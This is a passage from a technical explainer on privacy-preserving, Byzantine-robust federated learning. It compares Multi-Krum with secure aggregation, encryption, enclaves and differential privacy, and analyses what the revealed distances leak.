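gradient = (momentum(new) − β · momentum(old)) / (1 − β)

### Computing distances on hidden updates

The BREA protocol, by So and colleagues, combines Multi-Krum with secure aggregation through secret sharing. For each parameter of its update, a worker chooses a random polynomial whose value at zero is that parameter, and gives every other worker one point on the polynomial. If up to T workers may collude, the polynomial has degree T, so their T points reveal nothing about the parameter.

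Suppose T = 1 and two workers hold the updates 4 and 7. The first picks the line 4 + 3θ and the second picks 7 + θ. Each of three workers receives one point from each line.

| θ | Point on the first line | Point on the second line | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

Each of the three workers sends the server only the squared difference. These values lie on the parabola 4θ² − 12θ + 9, which the server can determine from three points. At θ = 0 the parabola equals 9, the squared distance between 4 and 7, so the server obtains the squared distance without receiving either number. With reports from additional workers, the server can also correct false values and fill in missing ones.

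The server then runs Multi-Krum on the distances and announces which workers it selected. The workers add up their points for the selected updates, and the server recovers the sum in the same way. It therefore learns all the pairwise distances and the sum of the selected updates, while every worker learns who was selected. So and colleagues suggest that honest workers refuse to respond when the selected set is too small, because if the server announced only one worker, the sum would be that worker's update. They also assume that the server does not collude with any worker.

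BREA requires

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

where D is the number of workers that may drop out. So and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 40 workers, f = 12, T = 7 and m = 13, which leaves room for only one dropout. BREA was about as accurate as averaging without an attack, but the Byzantine workers merely sent random vectors, which a distance test easily rejects. The protocol uses the repeated version of Multi-Krum and takes its guarantee from the 2017 proof sketch, so it inherits the gaps in that sketch.

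The main drawback is the extra communication, because each worker has to send every other worker a vector as long as its update. With 100 workers and a million parameters at four bytes each, each worker sends about 400 MB instead of 4 MB. At an upload speed of 1 MB/s, uploading would take nearly seven minutes per round instead of four seconds. Every worker also has to compute all the pairwise distances, which only the server does in ordinary Multi-Krum.

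*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) reduces the communication by cutting each update into K pieces and hiding all of them in one polynomial. Each point on the polynomial is 1/K as long as the update, but computing distances requires a second set of points. With 100 workers and up to ten attackers, ten colluders and ten dropouts, K can be 25, and each worker sends about 32 MB. Both communication figures exclude the data that workers publish so that others can check their points. This data grows with the length of the update in BREA but not in ByzSecAgg.

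*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses two servers instead. Each worker splits its update at random into two parts, for example 5 into 105 and −100, and sends one part to each server. The servers compute the distances together, using random numbers prepared in advance. One server obtains the distances and selects the updates, while the other obtains only the final output. This output is the same as ordinary Multi-Krum's. Workers upload twice as much data as usual but do not have to communicate with each other.

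The privacy disappears if the two servers share what they hold. He and colleagues are less clear about collusion between a server and a worker. They say their design tolerates it, but one of their key assumptions is that the servers have no incentive to collude with workers.

The overhead was moderate in the simulation, which had only five workers and therefore ten pairs of updates. With 100 workers there are 4,950 pairs, and the published protocol masks each pair separately. For a model with a million parameters, each server would have to send the other about 40 GB per round.

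The table compares the designs for 100 workers and a million parameters.

| Design | What a server learns | Collusion that breaks it | Upload per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Multi-Krum | Every update | None required | 4 MB |
| BREA (So and colleagues) | All distances and the sum of the selected updates | The server with any worker, or more than T workers | 400 MB |
| ByzSecAgg (Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues) | The same as in BREA | More than T workers, with or without the server | 32 MB |
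| Two servers (He and colleagues) | One learns all distances, the other only the output | The two servers | 8 MB |

### What the distances give away

All three private designs reveal the pairwise distances to a server. These distances determine the whole arrangement of the updates, except for its position and orientation. To see why, take the first update as the origin. For any two others,

(Vᵢ − V₁) · (Vⱼ − V₁) = ½ (‖Vᵢ − V₁‖² + ‖Vⱼ − V₁‖² − ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²)

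The right-hand side contains only squared distances, so the server can calculate every length and angle measured from V₁. It can then reconstruct the arrangement exactly, up to rotation, reflection and translation.

The updates 1, 2 and 4, for example, have the same pairwise distances as 11, 12 and 14, and as −1, −2 and −4. If the server also knows the average, as it does in BREA when it selects all the updates, it can rule out a shift, which leaves only 1, 2 and 4 and their mirror image, 3.67, 2.67 and 0.67.

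In a large model, the distances leave most of the detail in the updates hidden. The differences between 25 updates span at most 24 directions in a space of a million dimensions, and the distances do not reveal which directions those are. He and colleagues consider the leak unimportant because small differences in every parameter can produce the same distance as a large difference in one.

Their argument applies to parameter values, but distances can also reveal facts about the workers' data. If patients fall into two classes, the distance between two hospitals' gradients is roughly proportional to the difference in their shares of each class. A server with the model and a few public examples could estimate the gradient for each class, then use the distance to estimate how much the hospitals' shares differ. Sampling noise makes this estimate less accurate, but larger batches reduce the noise.

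A worker that colludes with the server can extract much more. Suppose one colluder sends the zero vector. Its distance from an honest update V is V's length. A second colluder sends a vector with the value c in parameter k and zero everywhere else, written c·eₖ. Then

‖V − c·eₖ‖² = ‖V‖² − 2c·Vₖ + c²

and the server can solve for Vₖ, the honest worker's value for that parameter. The same two vectors expose this value for every honest worker at once. Five colluders could read four parameters of every honest update in each round, even if Multi-Krum rejected all their own updates.

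Colluders can also test a guess about which examples an honest worker used by sending the gradient those examples would produce. A distance of zero would all but confirm the guess. BREA's assumptions exclude this kind of collusion. ByzSecAgg allows for it but lets the server learn the distances, so its guarantee doesn't prevent the attack.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) extends the approach to workers with different data. Its protocol mixes each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum or Multi-Krum, and its privacy guarantees hold however much computing power an attacker has. The server learns two sets of distances, one for choosing neighbours and one for scoring the mixed updates.

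In exact arithmetic, the second set gives the server no new information. Each mixed update is the average of a group that the server can identify, so the server can compute the distance between two mixed updates from the distances among the groups' members. The first set reveals more here than when all workers have similar data, because differences in the data account for more of each distance.

Other designs use encryption or special hardware to protect privacy. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses Paillier encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants. Computing a squared distance also requires multiplying two encrypted numbers, which Paillier does not support directly. The paper combines the encryption with a random projection that shortens the updates while roughly preserving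 the distances between them.

Compressing each update from a million parameters to 4,000 numbers would typically change the squared distance between two updates by about 2%. Multi-Krum could still reject a distant update. But in the million-parameter example, squared distances between honest updates vary by only about 0.14%, so the ranking among honest updates would be mostly random.

Choffrut, Sirdey and Guerraoui (2023) say in *SABLE* that the computation required for encryption had deterred attempts to build robust rules entirely on it. Their encrypted system uses the trimmed mean rather than Multi-Krum. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that even with encryption, workers' privacy is at risk if the server can decrypt their updates.

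*Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (2021) uses a trusted enclave, a part of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine. Ordinary graphics processors compute Multi-Krum's distances on masked updates, and only the enclave decodes the results. The workers have to trust the hardware instead of the server's operator.

A server that breaks the protocol is harder to defend against. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) show in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different workers, however many take part.

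### Adding noise for differential privacy

Cryptography hides the individual updates but not the output or, in these designs, the distances. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from such results by requiring that a change to one person's data change the probability of any result only slightly. The usual method is to limit the length of each contribution and add random noise, which can come from the server or the workers.

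If the server adds noise after selecting the updates, the noise doesn't affect the distance test. The workers are protected from each other but have to trust the server, which sees their updates without noise. Multi-Krum can require more noise than averaging. Suppose no update is longer than C. Changing one of 25 updates moves the plain average by at most 0.08C. With Krum, a tiny change can make the server select a different update, which moves the output by up to 2C. With Multi-Krum and m = 20, the change could replace five of the selected updates and move the output by up to 0.6C. The noise has to be large enough to cover these worst cases, unless a closer analysis rules them out.

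If workers add the noise themselves, it protects them from the server as well, but it also weakens the distance test. With noise of standard deviation s on each parameter, the expected squared distance between two honest updates rises from 2dσ² to

2d(σ² + s²)

With a million parameters and s = 0.001, the privacy noise alone would have a typical length of √d · s = 1, even if every worker computed a perfect gradient (σ = 0). For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the factor η in the 2017 theorem is 11.3, so the theorem would require a gradient longer than 11.3, while the gradient in the running example has a length of 0.1. The newer bounds reduce the required length to about 2.1 for Multi-Krum, which is still 21 times the gradient's length.

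When there is also sampling noise of σ = 0.001, the colluders' leeway grows from 1.25 to 1.77, and the false updates can shift Multi-Krum's output by 0.44 instead of 0.31. Larger batches reduce σ, but s stays the same unless the workers also add less noise.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021). They found that directly combining the standard methods for privacy and Byzantine resilience gives guarantees that worsen as the model gains parameters, which makes training large models impractical.

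The amount of noise workers must add depends on what they want to hide. To hide a worker's entire contribution, workers typically set s to about C, the maximum length of an update. With a million parameters, the noise is then about 1,000 times as long as the longest permitted update, so the distance test compares almost only noise. To hide only individual examples, a worker can limit each example's gradient to length C and divide the noise by the batch size. With 10,000 examples in a batch, the noise is then about 0.1C long.

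Momentum reduces the noise without weakening this protection. The worker adds noise to each gradient before averaging it into its momentum, so a server that undoes the averaging recovers only noisy gradients. With β = 0.99, both kinds of noise shrink by a factor of 14. In the example, the leeway falls from 1.77 to 0.13, and the shift in Multi-Krum's output falls from 0.44 to 0.03, which is less than the length of the gradient.

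Secure aggregation can further reduce the noise each worker needs to add. If others see only the sum of 20 updates, each worker can add about 1/√20 of the noise it would need on its own, because the noise accumulates in the sum. But if the protocol also reveals the distances between updates, only this weaker noise protects them.

He and colleagues prove that their two-server design is compatible with differential privacy, but only for plain averaging. In their construction, one worker adds the noise for the whole group, multiplied by n, to its own update. Multi-Krum would probably reject that update as an outlier, leaving no privacy noise in the output. So and colleagues leave combining differential privacy with BREA to future work. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) argues for combining differential privacy and Byzantine robustness in banking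 and healthcare, where institutions have strong reasons not to share raw data.

Noise from the workers does not always make Multi-Krum useless: in the comparison described earlier, it still beat the trimmed mean on similar data.
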